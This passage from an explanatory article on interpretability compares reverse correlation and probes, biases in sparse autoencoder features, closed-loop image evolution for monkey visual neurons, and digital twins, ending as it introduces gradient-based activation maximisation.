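The left side is the STA, with the label "has the concept" in place of a spike. The right side is d multiplied by a positive number, so the two always point in the same direction. The bias is the same as well. Suppose the label depends on the activations through a single filter k, for example because the researcher labels each passage by whether an SAE feature is active. If the activations are Gaussian with covariance C, then

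d ∝ C k  and  k ∝ C⁻¹ d

Real activations are not Gaussian, so in practice the correction is approximate.

A person usually supplies the labels, and a second concept may be correlated with the labeled one. Suppose concept A adds (1, 0) to the activations and concept B adds (0, 1). In the dataset, 90% of the passages with A also have B, compared with 10% of the passages without A. The difference in means between passages with and without A is then (1, 0.8), because B is 80 percentage points more common in the passages with A.

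*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studies how language models represent simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". It uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from activations. Its "mass-mean probe" scores an activation x by d·x, where d is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. A second version corrects for the covariance Σ of the activations around the mean of their own class (true or false), and scores x by d·Σ⁻¹x. This is equivalent to whitening the activations and then taking the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark prove that for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, would find the same corrected direction with unlimited data.

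In the example with A and B, the correction works better when there is less noise. If other influences add noise with a variance of 0.01 to each coordinate, the corrected direction is (1, 0.08), which gives B little weight. With a variance of 0.09, it is (1, 0.4). The probe gives B some weight because B is evidence for A in this dataset, which helps when the reading of A is noisy. This makes the probe more accurate on similar data but less reliable where A or B appears without the other. If the researcher instead chooses passages so that B is equally common with and without A, the difference in means is (1, 0) and needs no correction.

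Marks and Tegmark similarly combined datasets with opposite correlations between truth and text probability. In their statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation became −0.63, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but has a probable ending. Probes trained on both sets were more accurate on other datasets than probes trained on the original statements alone.

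### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings also have to choose between corrected and uncorrected directions. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which combines measurement channels to extract a signal, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

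Suppose electrode 1 picks up a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and electrode 2 picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the brain signal, so the filter that recovers it is (1, −1). But the signal appears only at electrode 1, so its pattern is (1, 0). Someone who treated the filter as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at electrode 2. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

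They prove that a single signal's pattern a follows from its filter w:

a ∝ C w

where C is the covariance of the channels. In one of their examples, two conditions differ in channel 1 but not at all in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best filter is (1, 2), which gives the uninformative channel twice the weight because it helps to cancel the noise. Channel 1 alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, and the filtered signal at 0.92. The noise covariance is [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]. Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (0.42, 0), which correctly shows that only channel 1 carries the signal.

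The pattern and the biased STA have formulas of the same form. An uncorrected STA therefore correctly shows which inputs tend to be present when the neuron fires, whereas the filter shows which inputs the neuron uses.

The filter is the better choice for reading a concept from activations, as long as the new data resemble the data used to estimate the covariance. If they don't, the correction may cancel interference that the new data don't contain. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the corrected probe only on held-out statements from the same dataset and the uncorrected probe on every other dataset.

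The pattern is the better choice for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Adding (1, 0) to the two electrodes imitates the brain signal's effect. Adding (1, −1) also puts an inverted heartbeat into electrode 2, which the brain signal never does. In an SAE, the encoder weights, W, are filters, and the separate weights that rebuild the activations serve as patterns.

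Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments mostly support using the difference in means. They tried to make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. A score of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model treated a steered false statement as confidently as an actual true one, or the reverse. On the 13-billion-parameter model, directions computed from the city statements scored 0.77 and 0.90 with the difference in means, against 0.13 and 0.19 with logistic regression. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap almost disappeared (0.58 and 0.89, against 0.55 and 0.99).

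Successful steering doesn't show that a direction has the right label. A direction computed from the difference in means between probable and improbable text, which had nothing to do with truth, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in the test statements.

### An accurate label for the wrong topic

With top-activating examples there is no matrix to invert, so correlated inputs can produce a wrong label that looks very accurate. Suppose 10,000 passages in a corpus mention hospitals. Of these, 9,000 also mention illness, as do 1,000 other passages. A unit responds only to hospitals, but someone reads its top-activating examples and labels it "illness".

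The label seems good. The unit is active on 9,000 of the 10,000 passages about illness, so the label's precision is 90%. Of the 10,000 passages on which the unit is active, 9,000 are about illness, so the label's recall is also 90%. Reading the top examples may not reveal the mistake either. If the unit responds equally to all mentions of hospitals, there is a 35% chance that its top ten examples are all about illness.

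The researcher can expose the error with a two-by-two test, using passages about illness only, hospitals only, both and neither. An illness-only passage might describe someone at home with a cold, and a hospital-only passage might be a contract for a hospital car park. With 100 passages of each kind, the label "illness" predicts the unit's activity correctly for 200 of the 400, which is no better than chance.

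The test also separates other possibilities that the corpus makes hard to tell apart:

| The unit responds to | Precision of "illness" | Recall of "illness" | Illness only | Hospitals only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 100% | 100% | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Hospitals | 90% | 90% | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Either one | 100% | 91% | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |
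| Only both together | 90% | 100% | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

In the original corpus, "illness" scores at least 90% on both measures for all four units. Of the 11,000 passages that mention at least one of the two topics, 9,000 mention both and only 2,000 mention just one. The "neither" passages are needed to rule out a unit that is active on everything, which would also pass the other three checks for "either one".

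### One neuron with several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how badly this can go wrong in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model, picked neurons at random from its last layer, and read the ten sentences that most activated each one.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Any one of these sets alone would have supported a confident label. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

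Random directions in activation space looked just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples were small (25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets), but the gap between 14% and the other two rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

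Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators who saw patterns too readily, but mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences close together within a region tend to be similar. The most extreme sentences along any direction are therefore likely to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other, and in a different dataset they come from a different neighbourhood.

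The formula Ck shows the same effect in a simpler form. Suppose a unit has the filter (1, 1). If the variance of the activations in a dataset is 100 times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, the STA is (100, 1), and if the reverse is true, it is (1, 100). The unit weighs the coordinates equally, but each STA makes it look as if only one of them matters. Most random filters would give similar results, because the STA leans towards the directions that vary most in the dataset.

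Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a BERT neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. That is still far more than independent chance would produce, so the study doesn't show that BERT's directions are meaningless. The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that such a test can reject a description that only fits one corpus, but can't show whether the model uses the direction.

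### How the training data shapes sparse autoencoders

Describing an SAE feature involves two ensembles of text, which often differ. The text used to train the SAE determines which features exist, and the other ensemble supplies the examples from which someone describes them.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, showed why an SAE's training data matters for safety. They trained two SAEs of the same size on the same layer of a small chat model, one on the Pile, a large general text corpus, and the other on chatbot conversations. They tried to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, from each SAE's features. A single feature from the chat SAE did this better than 32 features from the Pile SAE. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in the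 Pile that a feature for them would have done little to reduce the SAE's training loss. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The random weights an SAE starts from have a large effect on which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on identical data from Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Comparing SAEs trained on different datasets therefore requires a baseline from SAEs that differ only in their random start. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* provides one for the small model GPT-2. With 12,288 features, about 55% matched when only the random start differed, and between 6% and 29% matched when the training text differed. The lowest figure came from comparing simple children's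 stories with web text, but even two broad corpora, the Pile and RedPajama, reached only 29%.

Using text closer to what the model knows doesn't fully solve the problem. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text the model itself generated. For Pythia 2.8B, SAEs with different random starts shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% when the training text was a set of instructions unlike anything in the model's training data. But ordinary web text usually gave slightly more stable features than the generated text.

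The amount and selection of data also matter, according to more recent work. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference, compared with 29% for 50 million tokens. They also compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples produced features with better automatic description scores in 79% of comparisons, but the random samples gave more accurate reconstruction. The way training data is sampled can therefore make an SAE look easier to interpret.

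An auditor who finds no deception feature in a general-purpose SAE has only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Training an SAE on relevant text may help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text learned more specific and more interpretable medical features than general-purpose SAEs did. But even a promising feature may not work on all inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that features indicating whether a question was answerable transferred inconsistently to other kinds of questions.

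### Feature hedging

Correlations in the training data can also distort an SAE feature itself. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE mixes correlated concepts together when it has too few features to represent every concept separately.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose medicine adds (1, 0) to the activations and surgery adds (0, 1). Surgery never appears without medicine, so 30% of passages have the activations (1, 0), 10% have (1, 1), and the rest have (0, 0). The SAE has only one feature, with a direction of length 1, and is trained to reconstruct the activations as accurately as possible. If we ignore offsets and the penalty on active features, a pure medicine direction of (1, 0) gives an average squared error of 0.10. The best direction is about (0.96, 0.29), which reduces the error to 0.07. Including some surgery in the direction makes the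 reconstruction much better for the (1, 1) passages and only slightly worse for the (1, 0) passages.

This also affects the top-activating examples. The mixed feature activates at 0.96 on passages about medicine alone and at 1.25 on passages that also involve surgery. Every top example would therefore involve surgery, and a reader would choose a label that is much too narrow.

In simulations by Chanin and colleagues, a single feature learned one of two concepts cleanly when they occurred independently. The feature mixed the concepts when one occurred only with the other. It also mixed them when they were negatively correlated, and then it included a negative amount of the other concept. A stronger penalty on active features didn't help in either case, although it could prevent mixing when the concepts had a weak positive correlation.

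Hedging in real SAEs was measured by adding 64 new features to an existing SAE, continuing training, and calculating how far the old features shifted along the new ones. If the old features had been free of hedging, they should not have shifted. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as the number of features rose from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero.

Making an SAE larger worsens absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, leaving arbitrary gaps in the general feature's activity. The feature for words beginning with "sta" that was inactive on "state" looks like an example. A new test dataset can reveal hedging or absorption but can't fix either, because both are part of the SAE's weights.

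### Context takes the place of adaptation

When noise and photographs gave different filters for a real neuron, one possible explanation was that the neuron had adapted. This explanation mostly doesn't apply to AI units, because researchers normally study a model with its weights frozen. The same prompt then gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, no matter what the model processed before. So if two datasets suggest different descriptions of a unit, either the correlations in at least one dataset are misleading, or the unit responds to several things and each dataset contains only some of them. Further training changes the weights, so a description made before it needs checking again.

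Earlier text in the same prompt affects a unit and is the nearest equivalent to a neuron's recent history. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an SAE feature automatically labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The feature was active mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", and inactive on the word "coffee" alone.

Such effects can be quite regular. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept a target passage fixed in each of 1,000 prompts while changing the surrounding text or the presentation, and identified features that shifted in a particular direction on that passage. With new variants of the same changes, these features shifted in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen sets of features.

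Context is easier to study than adaptation because a researcher can put the same passage into as many prompts as necessary, starting afresh each time. But it is also easy to leave out. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested SAE features on excerpts of 32 tokens. Excerpts this short are convenient for comparing thousands of passages, but they can't show whether a feature depends on an instruction given 500 tokens earlier. In a safety audit, where a transcript may be very long, such an instruction could determine whether the model behaves deceptively.

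### Choosing and recording the inputs

A description is easier to judge if the researcher records the ensemble of inputs it is based on. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the corpus, its size and subject matter, the number of examples and how the researcher chose them, the number of separate samples, and the model that wrote the description. The record should also include the length and format of the prompts, because context can change the response. For an SAE feature, it should include the SAE's training data too.

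The researcher should then repeat the analysis on at least two unlike datasets, such as web text and chat transcripts, because two samples of web text may share the correlation that produced the mistake. It also helps to draw a second sample from the same dataset before interpreting a difference between datasets. Van der Ben and colleagues ranked features by how well automatic descriptions predicted their activity. On most of their measures, the ten best features from two samples of the same dataset overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Differences between datasets can also reflect real specialisation, since a feature for computer code should look different on Wikipedia. But specialisation is unlikely to explain why rankings were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

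If different datasets give the same description, the researcher still needs to break the correlations the datasets share. To do this, the researcher lists what else the top examples have in common and builds a two-by-two test for each plausible alternative. A large corpus may already contain the rare combinations these tests need. For example, a search for hospital passages without illness would find some. Otherwise, someone has to write them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) generated sentences from a grammar with separate settings for voice, tense, subject matter and sentiment, which lets a researcher vary one property while holding the others fixed.

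Like artificial images, artificial sentences have the drawback that the model may process them in unusual ways. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model and its SAEs on stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to the input. More SAE features became active as the number of typos increased. A unit that responds to a badly written test sentence may therefore be responding to the sentence's strangeness rather than its topic. The researcher can check this by making all four kinds of passage equally unusual, for example by editing the same natural passage to add or remove each topic.

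## Evolving images to drive a neuron

Neuroscientists use closed-loop searches, in which a neuron's responses determine which images come next, mostly in the higher visual areas, where averaging works badly.

### Why averaging fails in higher visual areas

In monkeys, visual signals pass from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to complex images such as faces, bodies and places. Random noise hardly ever produces such images. Suppose a cell fires only when 30 black and white pixels form one pattern. Noise produces that pattern about once in a billion images (2^30), so at four images a second the experimenter would wait more than eight years, on average, for the first spike.

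Real cells respond to partial matches, which shortens the wait for one to fire. But if a cell responds to a hand at many positions and sizes, the average of all the images that made it fire is an unrecognisable blur. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, note that averaging noise has not given useful results in higher visual areas because it can't capture nonlinear behaviour.

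Experimenters have therefore often relied on photographs they picked by hand. This works if they happen to include the right ones, but it can also lead them to name a cell after whichever picture in the set excites it most. In John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang calls the label "cat neuron" a possible "trap". Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, give the example of a neuron that responds strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, which don't belong to any one everyday category.

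### The loop, step by step

Charles Connor and colleagues had earlier used closed-loop searches to study how neurons in V4 and IT respond to shape. Ponce and colleagues extended the approach with an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The generator was trained on more than a million photographs, so its images share many of the photographs' statistics even when they show no recognisable object. The search is also smaller, because it covers 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608 pixel values. Ponce and colleagues named the method XDREAM.

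A run works as follows:

1. The program starts with 40 codes, which the generator turns into random grey textures.
2. A monkey looks at a fixed spot while each image appears once, for a tenth of a second. The image's score is the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, minus its background rate.
3. The program keeps the ten codes with the highest scores and passes them on unchanged.
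4. It makes 30 new codes by recombination. For each one it picks two parents from the current 40, favouring those with high scores, and takes about three-quarters of the numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other.
5. It then mutates the new codes. Each number has a one in four chance of shifting by a random amount.
6. The generator draws the resulting 40 codes and the loop returns to step 2. A run lasts up to 250 generations, or one to three hours.

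The chance that a code becomes a parent is proportional to exp(z/2), where z is how many standard deviations its score is above the generation's average. A code two standard deviations above average is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. This fairly mild selection keeps one image with a lucky score from taking over the population.

The loop uses only the scores, so the experimenter doesn't have to know the neuron's connections, whereas activation maximisation in AI models usually relies on the weights. But the loop needs graded responses. If the cell with the 30-pixel pattern stayed silent until all 30 pixels were right, an image with 29 correct pixels would score no better than one with 15, and the scores couldn't guide the search.

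### Results from 46 experiments

Ponce and colleagues ran the search 46 times in the IT cortex of six monkeys. Some recordings came from single neurons and others from several neurons near one electrode. The response to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 runs, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal.

In each generation, the monkey also saw 40 reference images, such as faces, body parts, places and line drawings. The highest response to an evolved image differed significantly from the highest response to a reference image in 25 of 46 runs, and in 24 of those 25 the response to the evolved image was higher. Natural images gave stronger responses than evolved ones in only a few experiments. In one of these, the site responded slightly more (by four spikes per second) to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown, whom the monkeys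 saw every day. The site's evolved images looked somewhat like this person. The reference sets contained between 108 and 2,550 images, so a photograph outside them may give a stronger response than the evolved image.

The search produced similar but not identical images when it was run on one neuron, Ri-10, on three different days. Each image showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Two days after the first run, the experimenters showed the neuron its evolved images again, along with 2,550 natural images. Five of the ten natural images that produced the strongest responses showed the head and torso of a monkey, which fits the evolved shape reasonably well.

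If an evolved image captures what drives a neuron, similar photographs should drive it too. To test this, Ponce and colleagues ranked large collections of photographs by their similarity to an evolved image, using the activations of AlexNet, an image classifier. They recorded the neuron's responses to the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar. In all three monkeys tested, responses tended to fall as similarity decreased. The evolved images evoked the strongest responses.

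They also tried the method in V1, where gratings can measure a cell's preferred orientation independently. Over six runs, the orientations in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with the tuning measured from gratings, compared with 0.01 when the pairings were shuffled.

### Tests on artificial units

Researchers can easily show an artificial network a million photographs to check whether the search missed a better image, which they can't do with a monkey. Ponce and colleagues evolved images for 100 units in each of four layers of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. In the first layer, a unit's weights directly give the best possible image, and the evolved images resembled it. In all four layers, the evolved images often activated the units more strongly than any of about 1.4 million photographs.

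*XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) extended these tests to other networks. One CaffeNet unit, trained to detect goldfish, reached an activation of 30.67 on the best of 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 on the best of all 1.4 million. A search that used only 10,000 images reached 72.42. The search also beat the best photograph in most of the other networks and layers, but not in the early layers of two networks.

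Real neurons are noisy, so Xiao and Kreiman added noise to the units by drawing each response from a Poisson distribution. The standard deviation is about 22% of the mean when a good image evokes 20 spikes on average, and 45% when it evokes five. Even at five spikes, the search found images that drove around half of the units more strongly than any photograph did, except in CaffeNet's deepest layer. In that layer, the search was not significantly better than showing random photographs, even at 20 spikes. This is a concern for work in IT, because neurons in higher visual areas, like units in deeper layers, tend to be more selective.

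The starting images mattered little. Final activations from ten different random starts usually varied by less than 10%. Starting from a unit's 20 best photographs helped somewhat in the later layers, but an experimenter wouldn't know which photographs those were. Starting from mediocre photographs was no better than starting at random.

The best search algorithm depended on the noise. Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate which changes to a code raise the response and then move in that direction. Without noise, both methods did better than the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers and worse in the earlier ones. With noise, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as both in every layer. The simpler method, which calculates slopes from differences between responses, often failed completely, probably because noise can easily hide a small difference.

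### The generator as a source of bias

The generator gives the search an input prior, because the search can find only images the generator can produce and more easily finds those it produces readily. In some of Ponce and colleagues' evolved images, a patch with a characteristic shape appeared to the right of centre. It also appeared in some simulated runs, so it came from the generator, not the neurons. A general preference for textures or whole objects would be much harder to notice from one generator's images than a patch that keeps appearing in the same place.

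Xiao and Kreiman found that a generator trained on scenes worked about as well as one trained on objects. Both had the same architecture, so the result is limited evidence that the choice of generator hardly matters. Wang and Ponce made a more demanding comparison by running two very different generators on the same recording site at the same time.

One generator was DeePSim, the type used in the 2019 experiments, which mostly produces textures and fragments. The other was BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects from 256 numbers. Half set the kind of object, and the other half set details such as its pose and size. BigGAN's images are statistically much closer to photographs, but DeePSim is better at reproducing an arbitrary photograph because BigGAN tends to draw an object whatever the target is.

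Wang and Ponce analysed 154 sessions from two monkeys, with most recordings coming from small groups of neurons. In each session they mixed the images from the two searches, so that tiredness or a drifting signal would affect both about equally. They counted a search as successful if the response in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

| Area | Texture generator (DeePSim) | Object generator (BigGAN) |
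|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the same sessions, DeePSim found images that drove strong responses at all ten V1 sites, and BigGAN found them at none. An experimenter who had only BigGAN might have concluded that these sites had no preferred image. So a failed search may reflect the generator rather than the neuron. The V1 sample is small, but a split of ten to zero is very unlikely to be chance. The test for success is somewhat lenient because it picks the best pair of generations after the fact, but this applies to both generators.

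BigGAN's images also evoked stronger responses at the start in all three areas, so early results would have favoured the wrong generator for V1 and V4. In V4 sessions where both searches succeeded, the final responses averaged 90% of the site's maximum with DeePSim and 78% with BigGAN. In posterior IT, both averaged 82%, but BigGAN took about 18 generations to get there and DeePSim about 22.

In John's article, Wang compares a mismatched neuron and generator to a patron and an artist who speak different languages. DeePSim and BigGAN differ in architecture, training objective and the features they represent, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they didn't separate these, so it's unclear which difference matters. They argue that DeePSim can't simply be easier to steer, because then it would have beaten BigGAN in every brain area. When they ran both generators on artificial networks, DeePSim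 did better in every layer, even the last one, which classifies objects. Tests on artificial units would therefore not have predicted the tie in posterior IT.

### What the two images have in common

At one posterior IT site, the search using DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface, and the search using BigGAN ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The two images gave similar firing rates, and the bird's neck had the same kind of curved edge as the brown surface. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have called this a bird site. At another site, both searches produced an orange-red feature in the same location, once inside a dark round object and once in a jumble of colours.

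Wang and Ponce tested whether this holds in general. For each search, they measured how well the image features at each location predicted the site's responses, to map the parts of the image that seemed to matter. Maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and almost zero for different sites. Whole images from the same site were also slightly more similar than images from different sites (0.414 versus 0.397 on a measure based on a neural network's activations).

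These differences are statistically significant but small. They support Wang and Ponce's view that posterior IT neurons often respond to local motifs that can occur in many objects. They don't show that any particular pair of images shares a motif, and some neurons may still respond to several unrelated things.

In posterior IT, the DeePSim and BigGAN images produced similar average firing rates, but the timing of the responses differed. The DeePSim images produced stronger responses between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and the BigGAN images did from 110 milliseconds onwards. The searches scored each image by its average response from 50 to 200 milliseconds, so these differences roughly cancelled out. An experimenter who scored only the first 90 milliseconds could have concluded that these sites prefer textures.

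### Bell-shaped and ramp-like tuning

Neuroscientists disagree about whether neurons in higher areas have a preferred image and respond less to images that differ from it in any direction, or respond more and more strongly as some property increases. Earlier studies of face cells reported the second pattern, in which the response curve is a ramp instead of a bell.

The same neuron's response can look bell-shaped or steadily rising, depending on the range of stimuli sampled. Suppose the response is exp(−x²/2), which peaks at x = 0. An experimenter who samples from −1 to 1 sees a bell-shaped curve, but one who samples from −3 to −1 sees the response climb steadily from 0.01 to 0.61 and might conclude that it has no peak.

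Wang and Ponce tested this in four monkeys. After a BigGAN search ended, they changed the final image step by step along 10 to 20 directions and recorded the responses. Among the directions that significantly affected firing, 52% of tuning curves were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps when the search had reached strong responses. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. The shape of a tuning curve therefore depends partly on how close the search came to a peak, and a ramp running through the final image suggests that the search stopped too early.

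### Other ways a search can mislead

A bell-shaped curve shows that the search reached a peak, but there may be a higher one elsewhere. The usual check is to repeat the search from different starting points and see whether it reaches similar response levels. Xiao and Kreiman's repeat runs reached similar levels but produced different images. When they blended the codes of two such images, units in the deeper layers often responded less to the halfway image than to either original. The two images could be on separate peaks, or on a curved ridge that the straight path between them leaves.

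Adaptation can also distort a search, because if a neuron becomes less responsive over two hours, later images look worse than they are. Responses to the reference images reveal this decline. For Ri-10, the response to the evolving images rose by 51.5 spikes per second during the run, while the response to the reference images fell by 15.5, so the evolved images improved despite some adaptation. The reference images may not contain the neuron's preferred feature, however, so they might not reveal adaptation that affects only that feature. To check for this, Wang and Ponce looked at 37 sessions in which they had shown the same optimised image more than 50 times. Only three recording channels showed a significant trend, and in all three the response rose slightly.

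Noise also inflates the scores of the selected images, because the search picks those that scored well on a single showing. Suppose each of the 40 images in a generation produces ten spikes on average. With Poisson noise, the ten highest scores will average about 14. XDream reduces this error by showing the ten selected images again in the next generation, where a lucky one will probably score lower. The highest score in the final generation is still likely to be too high. An experimenter can estimate the excess by showing that image several more times, as Ponce and colleagues did when they showed each of Ri-10's evolved images another 10 to 12 times.

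The last problem is that evolved images are hard to interpret. Ponce and colleagues describe one as face-like and advise readers to cover its right half to see this better. The advice is reasonable because the neuron mainly receives input from the left side of the view, but people easily see faces in almost anything. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* suggests that even a real response to a face-like image can be misleading. Face cells' responses to face-like objects were driven mainly by individual parts, such as round shapes or dark holes, which didn't need to be arranged like a face.

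Automatic labels can be just as misleading. For neurons that preferred places, Ponce and colleagues looked up the photographs most similar to the evolved images. The most common labels included "espresso maker", "whiskey jug" and "rock beauty", which is a fish. The photographs shared long contours, which none of the labels describes. Repeating the search with a second generator is a useful check, because a label such as "bird" becomes doubtful if the second search finds an image that drives the neuron just as strongly but contains no bird.

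### Digital twins

A closed-loop search uses up recording time and usually optimizes images for only one site at a time. Experimenters can instead train a network to predict the neuron's responses and run the search on that network, called a digital twin. They can test the twin on any number of images, without noise, and can use its weights to calculate how each pixel should change.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker and Sinz (2019) did this in mouse V1. On the first day, they showed each of five mice about 5,000 photographs while recording from more than 2,000 neurons. They then trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. It had three layers shared by all the neurons and a separate final step for each one, and it also took account of the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. The network achieved about 78% of the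 accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed. Overnight, they used it to design the image that would most excite each of 150 neurons per mouse, and on the following days they showed the mice these images while recording from the same neurons.

This last step matters because the twin's predictions may be wrong for images unlike those it was trained on. Optimisation makes such errors more likely, since it selects the image with the highest predicted response, and that prediction may be high only because of an error. Walker and Sinz therefore compared the designed images with several alternatives in the living animal. These included the neuron's linear filter, drawn as an image, and a Gabor patch, a small striped pattern that neuroscientists have long considered close to ideal for driving V1 neurons.

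| Compared with | Neurons tested | Responded more to the twin's image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The twin's images drove the neurons more strongly in most of the comparisons, though many of the individual differences were too small to be significant. Walker and Sinz also chose favourable neurons, ones that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well. Many of the more effective images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of the simple stripes that textbook accounts of V1 suggest.

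The comparison with the linear filter also connects this method to reverse correlation. If a neuron follows the linear-nonlinear model, its best image at a given contrast looks exactly like its filter. The two differed here, so the neurons were doing something more complicated. But when Walker and Sinz used the filter and the most exciting image as weights to predict responses, the filter predicted them better. An image that drives a neuron strongly may therefore not be a good summary of how the neuron responds to other images.

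In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and colleagues also used a network model to design images and tested them on real neurons, as Neuroscience News reported in *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*.

Ponce and colleagues built a twin that failed this test. They modelled two IT sites in one monkey by reweighting AlexNet's activations to match the sites' responses to natural images. The models predicted responses to natural images reasonably well, but they overestimated responses to images designed with their help and underestimated responses to images from the direct search, which drove the neurons more strongly. This shows that predicting responses to natural images accurately is not enough to make a twin's designed images trustworthy. It doesn't show that twins generally fail in IT, because the sample was tiny and this twin was simpler than Walker and Sinz's.

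Once a twin passes the test, researchers can use it for questions that would take too long to explore in an animal. For example, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used twins to study which changes to an image don't affect a V1 neuron's response, and again showed the synthesised images to the original neurons.

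## Searching for inputs that drive an AI unit

When neuroscientists evolve images for a neuron, they learn only how strongly it responded to each one. Researchers who have an AI model's weights can also calculate how a unit's response would change if any pixel became slightly lighter or darker. This makes the search much faster, but it produces inputs that look meaningless to people.

### Gradient ascent on an image

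Erhan, Bengio and others introduced activation maximisation in 2009. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the basic procedure. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and a(x) the unit's activation. The researcher starts from random noise and repeats the step

new x = x + ε · ∂a/∂x

The gradient, ∂a/∂x, gives the rate at which the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter. The step size, ε, is small. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so testing them one at a time would take more than 150,000 runs of the network for each step. Developers train networks with almost the same calculation, but they change the weights instead of the image.

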